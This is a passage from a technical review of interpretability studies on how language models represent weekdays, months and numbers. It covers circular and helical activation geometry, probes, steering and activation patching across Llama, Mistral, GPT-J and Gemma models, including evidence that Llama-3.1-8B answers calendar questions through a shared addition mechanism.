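Engels and colleagues also set Mistral 7B's activations at layer 5 to points that no real prompt produces. They tested a grid of points at 100 angles and at distances from the centre up to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's top answer at each one. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. But a map of top answers has sharp borders even when the probabilities change gradually, so it can't show how they change between two days.

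### Moving the answer at layer 28

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, looked at the probabilities instead. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and read the layer 28 activation at the last token of the prompt. They grouped the activations by the correct answer, so the centroid for Wednesday included both "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday". The points on their circle therefore correspond to answers, near the end of the network, whereas the earlier intervention changed the day named in the question.

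They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids. They then drew a second curve through the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together, and the distance between two outputs p and q is

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

This measure is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common. The outputs also form a loop in calendar order, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to the correct one.

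Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When straight-line distances between activations replaced distances along the curve, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53. These figures alone are weak evidence of a causal link, because any two loops that pass through the same seven days in the same order, at roughly even intervals, will produce a correlation close to 1.

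The steering experiments are more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one centroid to another in 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability passed smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they followed a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint, tokens unrelated to the calendar sometimes became more likely than any single day. They also scored each path by how far its outputs were from the curve of normal outputs. Steering along the curve scored 0.34 for weekdays and 0.36 for months, compared with 0.93 and 1.09 for straight lines.

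Part of that gap may come from how much of the activation Wurgaft and colleagues replaced. On the curved path, they changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation. On the straight path, they replaced the whole activation, which could disturb the output by itself.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a smooth path through the outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and moved towards the curve. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation along the paths the search found, compared with 42% for straight lines. For months, the figures were 75% and 32%.

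These results show that positions on the layer-28 curve control the output in an orderly way. They provide much less evidence about how the model uses the weekday in the question, because the model has nearly finished its computation by layer 28. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly, and they leave the study of intermediate quantities to later work.

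In an additional experiment on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, they grouped the centroids at layer 70 by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles made a shape like a curved cylinder. So even within a single type of question, the position of the answer "Wednesday" can depend on the number of days added.

### Seven steps from an early layer

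A smooth response at layer 28 might mean that the model represents positions between the days. It might also mean only that too few layers remain to do anything complicated with the change. Gupta and colleagues tested this by steering much earlier, at the weekday token in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. They drew the same kind of curve through the seven centroids and set the activation to

x = a + σ(u) − c

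where a is the original activation, σ(u) is the chosen point on the curve and c is the centroid of the day in the prompt. This moves the day but leaves the rest of the sentence's contribution in place.

As they moved around the curve at a constant speed, the output changed in seven steps, hardly changing near each day and changing quickly in between. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. The steps became sharper from layer 3 to layer 31, so the network builds them up gradually rather than producing them only in the final conversion into words.

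Most of these tests used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Calendar questions make a model likely to name a day, which could itself make the output change in steps. The seven day names received about 74% of the next-token probability in the questions, compared with 2% at the end of the sentences. Gupta and colleagues then repeated the test on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. Steering at the weekday token in layer 2 again changed the output in steps, and steering at the last token in layer 28 again changed it smoothly. The two groups therefore agree that steering at layer 28 is smooth but disagree about what that means.

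To measure the effect without following a particular path, Gupta and colleagues used the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. Each entry J_ij gives the change in number i of the layer-28 activation, at the token where they read it, for a tiny change in number j of the layer-2 activation. Its Frobenius norm

‖J‖ = √(Σ J_ij²)

summarises the sensitivity to small changes in every direction at once. They calculated it at 56 positions around the curve and 17 distances from the centre. Sensitivity had seven low points, one at each day, and the low regions continued outwards beyond the curve like the spokes of a wheel.

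They also measured sensitivity in particular directions. The table shows how many times more sensitive three models were between days than at them.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the curve's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
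| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large mostly for movement along the curve, from one day towards the next. Overall sensitivity in Llama-3.1-8B is only 12% higher between days. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, shows a clear effect only along the curve. The ratios for Llama-3.1-8B were similar on the calendar questions, at 3.56 along the curve and 1.22 overall.

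The seven peaks remained, though the changes became smaller, when Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output before calculating the probabilities. They did this because steering strongly changes the logits for "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, even where their probabilities are tiny, so the seven names peaking one after another could look like seven steps. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern.

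Results for individual tokens also indicate that the day names don't explain the effect, although they make it larger. Each day name's logit changed most near its own day, once per lap, while the tokens whose logits changed seven times per lap weren't weekday names. The output directions of those tokens were no closer to the day names' directions than those of randomly chosen tokens.

Gupta and colleagues interpret the seven low points as seven separate states, partly because earlier research found that models respond little to small changes around activations that occur in normal use. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of such activations. The curve between days is also interpolated, so a different curve might give somewhat different results. But the steps, together with the finding that ordinary text produces almost no activations between days, make it unlikely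 that the layer-2 circle works as a continuous dial.

This limits what the day-to-day swaps show, even though they worked in both early-layer experiments. If the later layers treated the seven points as labels and looked up each answer in a table, replacing Monday's point with Thursday's would work equally well. The swaps show that later layers get the day from the circle, but not that they calculate by turning around it. Feucht and colleagues trace the calendar answers of Llama-3.1-8B to a mechanism for ordinary addition.

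### A date the probe can read but the model doesn't need

The same caution applies even more strongly when the evidence comes from a probe and nobody has changed the activations. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) studied questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?", where the answer is 99. Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 42% of the questions correctly.

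A linear probe at layer 1 explained about 98% of the variation in the sine and cosine of the day of the year. When Fadnavis and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the activations, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points, about as much as when they removed random directions. They also used a version of DAS to find four directions whose removal would hurt performance most, and removing those took accuracy from 42% to zero.

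They call the angle between the two subspaces the readout–mediator angle. The readout is what a probe can decode, and the mediator is what the answer depends on. If the rows of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces with k dimensions each, the angle is

θ̄ = (1/k) Σ arccos σᵢ(UVᵀ)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of UVᵀ, which are the cosines of the principal angles. For two random subspaces in a space of d dimensions, the average of cos²θ is k/d. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so two random planes should be about arccos √(2/2304) = 88.3 degrees apart. The measured angle was also about 88 degrees, which means that the probe was no closer to the damaging directions than a random plane would be.

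The angle alone doesn't show that the probe's directions are unimportant. That conclusion rests on the removal test.

Fadnavis and colleagues argue that a gap of this kind is normal, because different factors determine which direction a probe finds and which one the model uses. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, s + n and n, where s is the date and n is some unrelated quantity. The best linear probe for s subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels n, but the model might use only the first coordinate. Removing the probe's direction changes both coordinates to s/2 + n. The date still affects the first coordinate, so the model may still be able to use that information.

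A probe can also score highly on a model that has learned nothing about dates. In Pythia 1.4B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, the date probe already explained 95.6% of the variation before training began, when the weights were still random. Different dates produced different activations, which was enough for the probe to fit.

The other half of the result, that the four DAS directions carry the calculation, is less well supported. Geiger and colleagues designed DAS to swap a quantity between two prompts and check for a specific new answer. Here the search was only for damage, with no requirement that changing one date in the subspace would change the answer by the right number of days.

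Removing the four directions also took away about 19% of the activation's length, compared with 3% for a probe subspace of the same size and 4% for random directions. The model then stopped beginning its answers with a whole number. Its loss on the correct answer rose by 69, while giving every token in Gemma's vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of only about 12. Zero accuracy could therefore mean that the model had lost the information about what kind of answer to give, even if it still represented the dates.

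It is unclear what the four directions represent. They line up best with the embeddings of month names such as "January", which suggests calendar content. But the sparse autoencoder features closest to them at layer 1 respond to forms of the verb "to be", which appears in the wording of duration questions.

To check for general damage, Fadnavis and colleagues also removed the directions on 240 prompts with no dates. Accuracy didn't change on addition and counting, but it fell by 10 points on questions about what remains after some items are taken away. The directions are therefore fairly specific to duration questions, though they could be specific to the form of those questions without encoding the dates.

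The finding about the probe is firmer. Two standard erasure methods, which remove more of what a linear probe can find, didn't lower accuracy either. In single-digit addition, the probe had perfect accuracy, and removing its directions also made no difference. DAS ablation at the same rank caused large drops in three more models, with up to 9 billion parameters.

This result is compatible with the weekday experiments, where a sine and cosine probe steered the answers well. Engels and colleagues showed that the circle is sufficient by writing in a new day and averaging out everything else. Fadnavis and colleagues removed the date directions and kept everything else, which showed that those directions aren't necessary. Both results could occur in a model that stores the same date in several places.

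The probes also differ. Engels and colleagues restricted theirs to the five directions in which the activations varied most, while the date probe ended up using directions in which they varied less than in random ones. Running both tests on the same prompts with the same probe would show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

A probe's success in two contexts isn't enough to show that they share a circle. If a probe fitted on stories also identifies the day in calendar questions, the day can be read from the same directions in both, but the model may use other directions to answer the questions. A probe's failure to transfer is just as ambiguous, as the task probe's collapse between layers 8 and 6 shows.

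A convincing test would fit the circle in one context, use it to write a new day into the model's activations in the other, and check whether the model gives the answer that the new day implies. It would also need a control that changes the activations by the same amount in other directions. The experiment with the text-derived plane in Mistral 7B comes closest to this standard, but only for weekdays and only for the plane, not the angles within it.

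## Numbers in sums, quantities and strings of digits

A weekday name almost always refers to a day, but the numeral 911 can be a quantity, a year or a telephone number. A model might represent it differently in each case. The most detailed causal evidence comes from addition, the task for which researchers first proposed the number helix.

### Fitting the helix to sums

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave three open-weight models all 10,000 sums a + b with both numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J (an older model with six billion parameters) 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. They did most of their detailed work on GPT-J because its MLPs have a simpler design.

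To choose the periods, they ran GPT-J on the whole numbers up to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added 100 because it was also strong and because we write numbers in base 10. This evidence is only suggestive, since the peak at 2 disappeared when they analysed one more number.

They then fitted the helix, which has nine terms with four periods, to the activations at the first number, a, of each sum a + b. To test the fit, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation there with the helix's prediction for a, and measured how much the logit of the answer to a + b rose. They compared this with patching in the whole real activation for a, its nine leading principal components, the circles without the line, and a ninth-degree polynomial in a.

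The table gives the average rise from the whole activation in GPT-J, then the share of that rise that each other method produced. It covers addition and the five other tasks tested, using each method's best layer.

| Task | Rise from whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
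| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| x, if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

For addition, the helix reproduced the effect of the whole activation more closely than the nine principal components did. A helix fitted with the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the flexibility of a nine-term formula doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix directions impaired addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

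The helix explains less than the principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation, with the widest gap on multiplication. On division, a polynomial does as well as the helix, perhaps because the rounded answer depends mostly on the size of a and very little on its last digit. The result for the equation is harder to explain, because the answer is simply a.

These comparisons vary the context less than they seem to. Every prompt for GPT-J begins "Output ONLY a number.", and in all but the equation the numeral a comes next. As with the dates that came before their question, the activation at a is identical whether the prompt goes on to add, subtract, multiply or divide. The table therefore shows that one activation contains a helix that is nearly enough for addition, along with other structure that later layers use for multiplication and division. It doesn't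 show that the helix stays the same when the context changes. Only the equation puts different text before the numeral, and Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a new helix there instead of testing the one from addition.

### Adding by turning

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models add with a method called the Clock, which earlier researchers had found in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Each number is an angle on each circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. One unit is 180 degrees on the period-2 circle, 72 on the period-5 circle and 36 on the period-10 circle, so adding 4 to 18 turns the angle on the period-10 circle by 144 degrees.

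| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Sum, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | The answer is even |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | It leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | Its last digit is 2 |

For 18 + 4, these circles narrow the answer to 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on. The period-100 circle picks out 22, because the angles for 18 and 4 add up to the angle for 22 (64.8 + 14.4 = 79.2 degrees). The linear term also gives 22. The model therefore doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens.

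The model stores coordinates, though, not angles. It would need something equivalent to

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

which involves multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities like this, but they couldn't isolate the calculation.

Researchers did find where the main steps of addition happen in GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

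GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. Its wrong answers were 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%, as we would expect if the fast circles were accurate and the model's representation of size was less so. A line alone would be much worse. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a line that fit GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding along it correctly solved fewer than 20% of the sums with answers below 100.

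The evidence for the Clock is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. The helix at the first number works well, but the helix for a + b explains less of the activation at the last token, so the model may use other methods too. Feucht and colleagues could steer the model's calendar answers with probes trained on addition, so its periodic number features also matter outside sums.

### Numerals as strings of digits

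Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B prompts containing only a numeral between 1 and 2,000. They fitted a separate circular probe for each digit to the activation at the numeral's last token. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of an unseen number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Accuracy in most other bases rarely passed 20%, and a single circular probe for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

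A circle for the units digit is the same as the helix's period-10 circle. But a circle for the tens digit puts 20 and 29 at the same point, while the helix's period-100 circle separates them by 32 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark have some evidence for the period-100 circle in GPT-J. When they fitted a period-100 helix without any number ending in 3, 93 landed between 89 and 95.

Levy and Geva also intervened in Llama 3 8B, using the prompt "x + 0 =". Reversing both coordinates of a digit's circle is a half turn, which should add 5 to that digit, turning 375 into 325, for example. At layer 3, this produced the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and something close to it in about half. An equivalent edit along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but other information in the activation must too. Here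 too the context is effectively unchanged, because x comes first in both prompts and so has the same activation.

In a stricter test, Levy and Geva applied the probes fitted on numerals to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. The probes identified 68.6% of the words at the best layer. This is good evidence that numerals and words share directions, but nobody changed the words' activations to see whether the model uses those directions. *Beyond Language* (2026) does report an intervention across formats. When the last token's activation in a prompt in mathematical notation was replaced with one from English prose, 65% to 73% of the model's top ten predictions remained. The intervention replaced the whole activation, so it provides little evidence about number features in particular.

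### Does calling it a string change the number?

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate how similar two numbers from 0 to 999 are. They compared the ratings with two distances. Edit distance is the smallest number of digits that have to be changed, inserted or deleted to turn one numeral into the other. The numerical distance is logarithmic, and works out at almost exactly

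d(x, y) = 1 − (smaller number ÷ larger number)

The researchers then wrote the numerals in programming notation, as int(785) for a whole number and str(785) for a string. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explained by itself, averaged over the six models.

| Prompt | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 21% |
| int( ) | 65% | 16% |
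| str( ) | 41% | 31% |

Context therefore changes how much each kind of similarity affects the ratings, but both still have an effect. Numerical distance explained more of the ratings than string similarity did, even when the prompt called the numerals strings.

That evidence comes from the models' answers. To look inside Llama-3.1-8B, Marjieh and colleagues fitted linear probes at the last token of the plain prompt, the colon after "Rating". The output of a probe trained to predict numerical distance had a correlation of 0.92 with that distance. The output of a second probe, trained to predict edit distance, had a correlation of 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance. The last token therefore carries information about both distances, but the probes measured the result of a comparison, not the representations of the numerals. They weren't run on the int and str prompts,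 so we don't know whether the notation changes the activations at the numerals or only how later layers compare them.

The mixture can lead to wrong answers about measured quantities. One prompt asked whether a solution of 685 or 791 parts per million was the closest available substitute for one of 785. On three-digit problems like this, Llama-3.1-8B chose the option with more matching digits 37% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that convert text into vectors for search, where numbers with shared digits often had more similar vectors than numbers close in value.

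The helix may explain this mistake. The numerals 685 and 785 fall on the same point of all four circles because they differ by 100, while 791 and 785 fall on different points of three of them. A model that relied more on the circles than on size would make the mistake. This is a conjecture, because Kantamneni and Tegmark tested sums of numbers below 100 and found signs that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space.

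### Logarithmic spacing

On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for this spacing with copying prompts such as "14=14, 103=103, 9=9, 1005=". They read the activation at the final equals sign, just before the model repeats the number, and reduced it to one dimension. They estimated β, the factor by which the gaps grow from one power of ten to the next. β is 1 if the spacing is logarithmic and 10 if it is even.

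With PCA, β was 0.83 in Llama-2-7B and 1.05 in Mistral 7B. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 1.14, but the numbers were badly out of order along that component (rank correlation 0.41), so this value means little. A supervised method, which looks for the direction most closely related to the numbers' values, greatly improved the order in Llama-3.1-8B (to 0.93) and raised β to 2.00. In Mistral 7B it raised β to about 15, with a large margin of error. The measured spacing therefore depends heavily on which direction the experimenter chooses, and no intervention shows which one the model uses.

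*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) examined the activation at the numeral itself, in sentences such as "The number 70 is a quantity". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, logarithmic distance explained 83% to 88% of the variation in the distances between the numbers' activations at the best layers, compared with 14% to 32% for ordinary distance. Cacioli planned to look for periodic structure only if these fits were poor, so never ran that test.

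The choice of numbers would have hidden most of the periodic structure anyway, because 16 of the 26 values are multiples of ten, which all fall at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The experiment is good evidence that widely separated numbers are spaced logarithmically, but it is hardly any evidence against the helix.

Cacioli also took a direction for magnitude from these sentences and moved activations along it in a different kind of prompt, which asked which of two quantities is larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of the Llama model, this changed the probability of the answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the effect was barely larger than for random directions. The effect at layer 5 is small, but this is one of the few cases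 where a direction found in one numerical context changed answers in another.

Durations and distances were also spaced logarithmically. But the model's representations of the same amount in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less alike than its representations of different amounts in the same unit, so they depend on the unit as well as the amount.

### Years and other ordered things

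AlQuabeh and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of places, and read the activation at the question mark. The numeral hasn't appeared at that point, so the probe reads an answer the model is still computing. The best direction put birth years largely in order (a rank correlation of 0.84), and populations less so (0.63).

They describe the birth years as strongly compressed, but years are a poor test of compression because logarithmic and linear scales are almost the same over a century. The midpoint between 1900 and 2000 is 1949.4 on a logarithmic scale and 1950 on a linear one.

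Years written in text also have a regular layout. Karkada and colleagues describe historical years as lying along a smooth curve, which they explain in the same way as the circle of months. In GPT-2, twentieth-century years form a loop. None of this work compared a year with the same numeral used as a quantity.

Models' activations for numbers look much less orderly in ordinary web text than in repeated sentences. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, labelled numbers in web text by order of magnitude and averaged the activations for each label in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. Four or five principal components were needed to capture 90% of the variation between the averages, which showed no clear progression from small to large. Bracket nesting depth and table column position needed only one component, and indentation in Python code needed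 two or three.

Part of the disorder may come from the labels, which put every number from 1,000 to 9,999 in the same magnitude and so average years, prices and populations together. For brackets, depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical in Gemma 2 2B and only depth 0 stood apart, so the single component may mostly separate text inside brackets from text outside them. Bassi and Tomar swapped the main directions between labels, but they measured the effect on a probe and not on the model's output.

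There is also little sign of a shared representation of order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that digits, months and adjectives of size each occupy their own subspace.

### A periodic pattern that a probe can't use

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied numbers with no prompt at all. They used token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any context has an effect. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. (The pattern may not be universal: *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B deviates from it.)

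A peak doesn't guarantee that the last digit is easy to read. Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older type, on the same text. The LSTM had the larger peak, but a linear probe for the last digit scored no better than chance on it. On the Transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

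A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. It represents each number from 0 to 99 by u + Bt, where u is the units digit and t is the tens digit. If B is 0.01, numbers with the same last digit are close together, with 8 at 8.00 and 18 at 8.01. If B is 1, the representation is the sum of the digits, so 9, 18 and 27 are all represented by 9. The peak at period 10 is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on the average values for each last digit.

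This is a reason to distrust Fourier plots that no other evidence supports. It doesn't undermine the helix in GPT-J, because Kantamneni and Tegmark showed by patching that the fitted circles affect the model's answers.

### The same answer from a sum, a difference or a picture

The most direct transfer test comes from Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*. They asked Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts images, to add or subtract numbers given as text or as a picture. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they used DAS at the last token of the prompt to find 22 directions that they could replace to change the answer as intended.

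They then intervened on one kind of problem using directions learned from another. Directions borrowed between addition and subtraction had 77.3% of the effect of the problem's own directions. Directions borrowed between text and images, with the operation unchanged, had 53.2%. Rotating the changes in activation and rescaling them by a single factor raised this to 91.4%. The arrangement of the answers is therefore nearly the same for text and images, but much of it lies in different directions.

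The helix explains less in Gemma 4 12B, where the 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier features recovered 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma writes its answers digit by digit, so Juan and colleagues also checked whether the directions encoded more than the next digit. They separated out the 9 directions that determine the next digit and swapped the other 13 between answers with the same first digit. The first digit stayed the same, and the second changed to match the new number in 77.6% of cases.

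### One activation, several descriptions

Periodic, linear and logarithmic descriptions can all fit the same activations because each measures something different. If the parts of a helix are perpendicular, the squared distance between the activations for a and a + n is

c²n² + Σ 4r² sin²(πn/T)

where c is the length of one step along the line, and the sum runs over circles of radius r and period T. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 contribute nothing when n is a multiple of ten, so an experiment on round numbers sees mainly size. A circular probe ignores the line, and a linear probe for size can average out the circles. Replacing the line with a logarithmic curve would change the long distances and leave the short ones almost as they were.

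High-dimensional probes make it even harder to tell whether a model represents numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Cacioli's probe for the logarithm fitted its 26 values perfectly at every layer, but with 4,096 dimensions, a probe for the number itself could also have fitted perfectly.

To show that two descriptions coexist, an experimenter has to find both in the same activation and change them separately. The patches in GPT-J come close to this. Patching the circles alone had 82% of the full effect on sums, and adding the line raised this to 86%. None of these experiments has shown that one description replaces another, which would require putting different text before the same numeral and finding that a component has gone or no longer affects the answer. Hu, Niu and Varma did vary the text around the numbers 1 to 9, but found the same shape in largely different directions.

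| Form of the number | Readout position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Term in a sum | The numeral | Intervention (Kantamneni and Tegmark) |
| Numeral alone | Its last token | Probe, then intervention in "x + 0 =" (Levy and Geva) |
| Number word | Its last token | Probe from numerals (Levy and Geva) |
| Quantity in a sentence | The numeral | Distances, then a weak intervention in comparisons (Cacioli) |
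| Pair to compare | Last token of the prompt | Probe (Marjieh and colleagues) |
| Number to copy | Final equals sign | PCA and a supervised linear fit (AlQuabeh and colleagues) |
| Birth year or population | Question mark | Supervised linear fit (AlQuabeh and colleagues) |
| Token without context | Token embedding | Probe (Fu and colleagues) |
| Result of a text or image problem | Last token of the prompt | Intervention (Juan and colleagues) |

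None of these researchers fitted a helix to a numeral in sums and then used it to change the activation at the same numeral when it was a measured quantity, a year, a telephone number or a word. Nobody compared the activation at 1950 in "in 1950" with that in "1950 metres", or the activation at 785 in int(785) with that in str(785). The int and str prompts would be the easiest to start with, because the notation comes before the numeral and so can affect its activation, and Marjieh and colleagues have already shown that the notation changes the models' answers.

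## One addition mechanism for numbers, weekdays, months and hours

Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers "February" when asked "What month is six months after August?" Feucht and colleagues found that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than starting at August and turning halfway round a circle of months. The addition takes place in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, and many of the same neurons also add plain numbers, weekdays and hours. These neurons use periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit base-10 numbers, even though a year has 12 months and a week has 7 days.

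The study covers 288 questions about months, 98 about weekdays, 1,152 about hours on a 24-hour clock, and 10,000 plain sums such as "6+8=". The calendar offsets are at most twice the length of the cycle, so the month questions go up to 24 months ahead.

### Crossing the end of the year

On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other. To check whether that step is harder for the model, Feucht and colleagues numbered the months from January = 1 and added the offset without starting again after 12, so the raw sum for "three months after November" is 14. They did the same for weekdays, counting from Monday = 1, and for hours, counting from 00:00 = 0.

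| Task | Accuracy when the raw sum stays within the first cycle | Accuracy when it goes beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

Questions with larger raw sums tend to have longer offsets, which might be harder for other reasons. But even when the offset was no longer than one cycle, most of the mistakes came from questions that crossed the end of the cycle. The model seems to treat the calendar as a list with a beginning, which is consistent with adding first and converting the sum afterwards.

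The conversion gets less reliable as the sum grows. Accuracy on months was 68% for raw sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. Like the models that Engels and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B does worse on explicit modular sums than on the matching calendar questions. It therefore probably doesn't use a general ability to take remainders when it converts 14 into February. It may instead have learned that 13 goes with January, 14 with February and so on. Feucht and colleagues left the conversion step for later work.

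### Finding the layer where the sum appears

Patching whole activations showed roughly when the offset and the starting day reach the last token. The offset arrives by layer 15. When the researchers patched the last token's activation from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday", the model answered Saturday, two days after Thursday, 81% of the time. The starting day arrives slightly later, probably in layer 18.

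They then used DAS to find separate subspaces at the last token for the starting point, the offset and the answer. They trained DAS independently for each task, on pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often patching each subspace produced the predicted answer on new pairs.

| Task | Starting point, before the layer-18 MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
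|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Patching the starting month succeeds about 80 percentage points less often after the MLP than before it, because the model has by then combined the month with the offset. The timing is the same for plain sums, but the two numbers are hard to separate even before the MLP, which Feucht and colleagues take to mean that the model has already mixed them to some extent.

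Four separate searches ended at the same layer. That alone doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because one layer can perform several unrelated calculations. Feucht and colleagues tested whether the tasks share a mechanism by moving results from one task into another.

### Moving a sum into a calendar question and back

They ran the model on "6+8=" and patched the result into a month question at layer 18, replacing only the combined answer subspaces of the two tasks. If the model represents both results as numbers, it should finish the month question by converting 14 into February. The model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy on questions with sums of that size. The model answered "14" only in the hours task, where the answers are numbers.

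Feucht and colleagues also ran the reverse patch, from month questions into plain sums. "Two months after January" and "four months after November" both have the answer March, but their raw sums are 3 and 15, which are the same point on a circle of twelve months. After the patch, the model gave different numbers for questions with the same answer month, and those numbers matched the raw sums. The patch never made the name of a month more likely. So at layer 18 the model holds information that a position on the month circle can't supply.

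The hours task shows that the model adds first and then wraps the sum around at 00:00. Patches from the middle layers into plain sums produced the raw sum, while patches from later layers produced the wrapped hour.

Some answers were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds in calendar questions. The periods they found for addition (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) would also produce this error, because 14 and 114 fall on the same point of every circle, as 685 and 785 did earlier.

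It is less clear how often the model computes the right sum but then gives the wrong month. Feucht and colleagues report that patching exposed the correct sum in 63% of interventions on month questions that the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the raw sum is 30. But elsewhere they describe a rate of over 60% for month questions in general, counting answers that were 100 too high. The 63% therefore probably covers both right and wrong answers. Since the model answers 65% of all month questions correctly, an overall rate of 63% could come almost entirely from questions it gets right. A separate rate for the wrong answers would show how often the error comes from converting the sum to a month.

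### Steering the calendar with probes for sums

Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on plain sums and used these probes to change answers to calendar questions. For each period T, a pair of probes predicted the sine and cosine of 2π(a + b)/T from the activation at the last token. The researchers tried periods up to 150 and kept the six listed above. When they applied these probes to the calendar questions, they again saw circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

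To steer a question towards a new raw sum n′, they read the sine and cosine for each period, calculated the distance r of that point from the centre, and moved the activation so that the two probes would read

(αr sin(2πn′/T), αr cos(2πn′/T))

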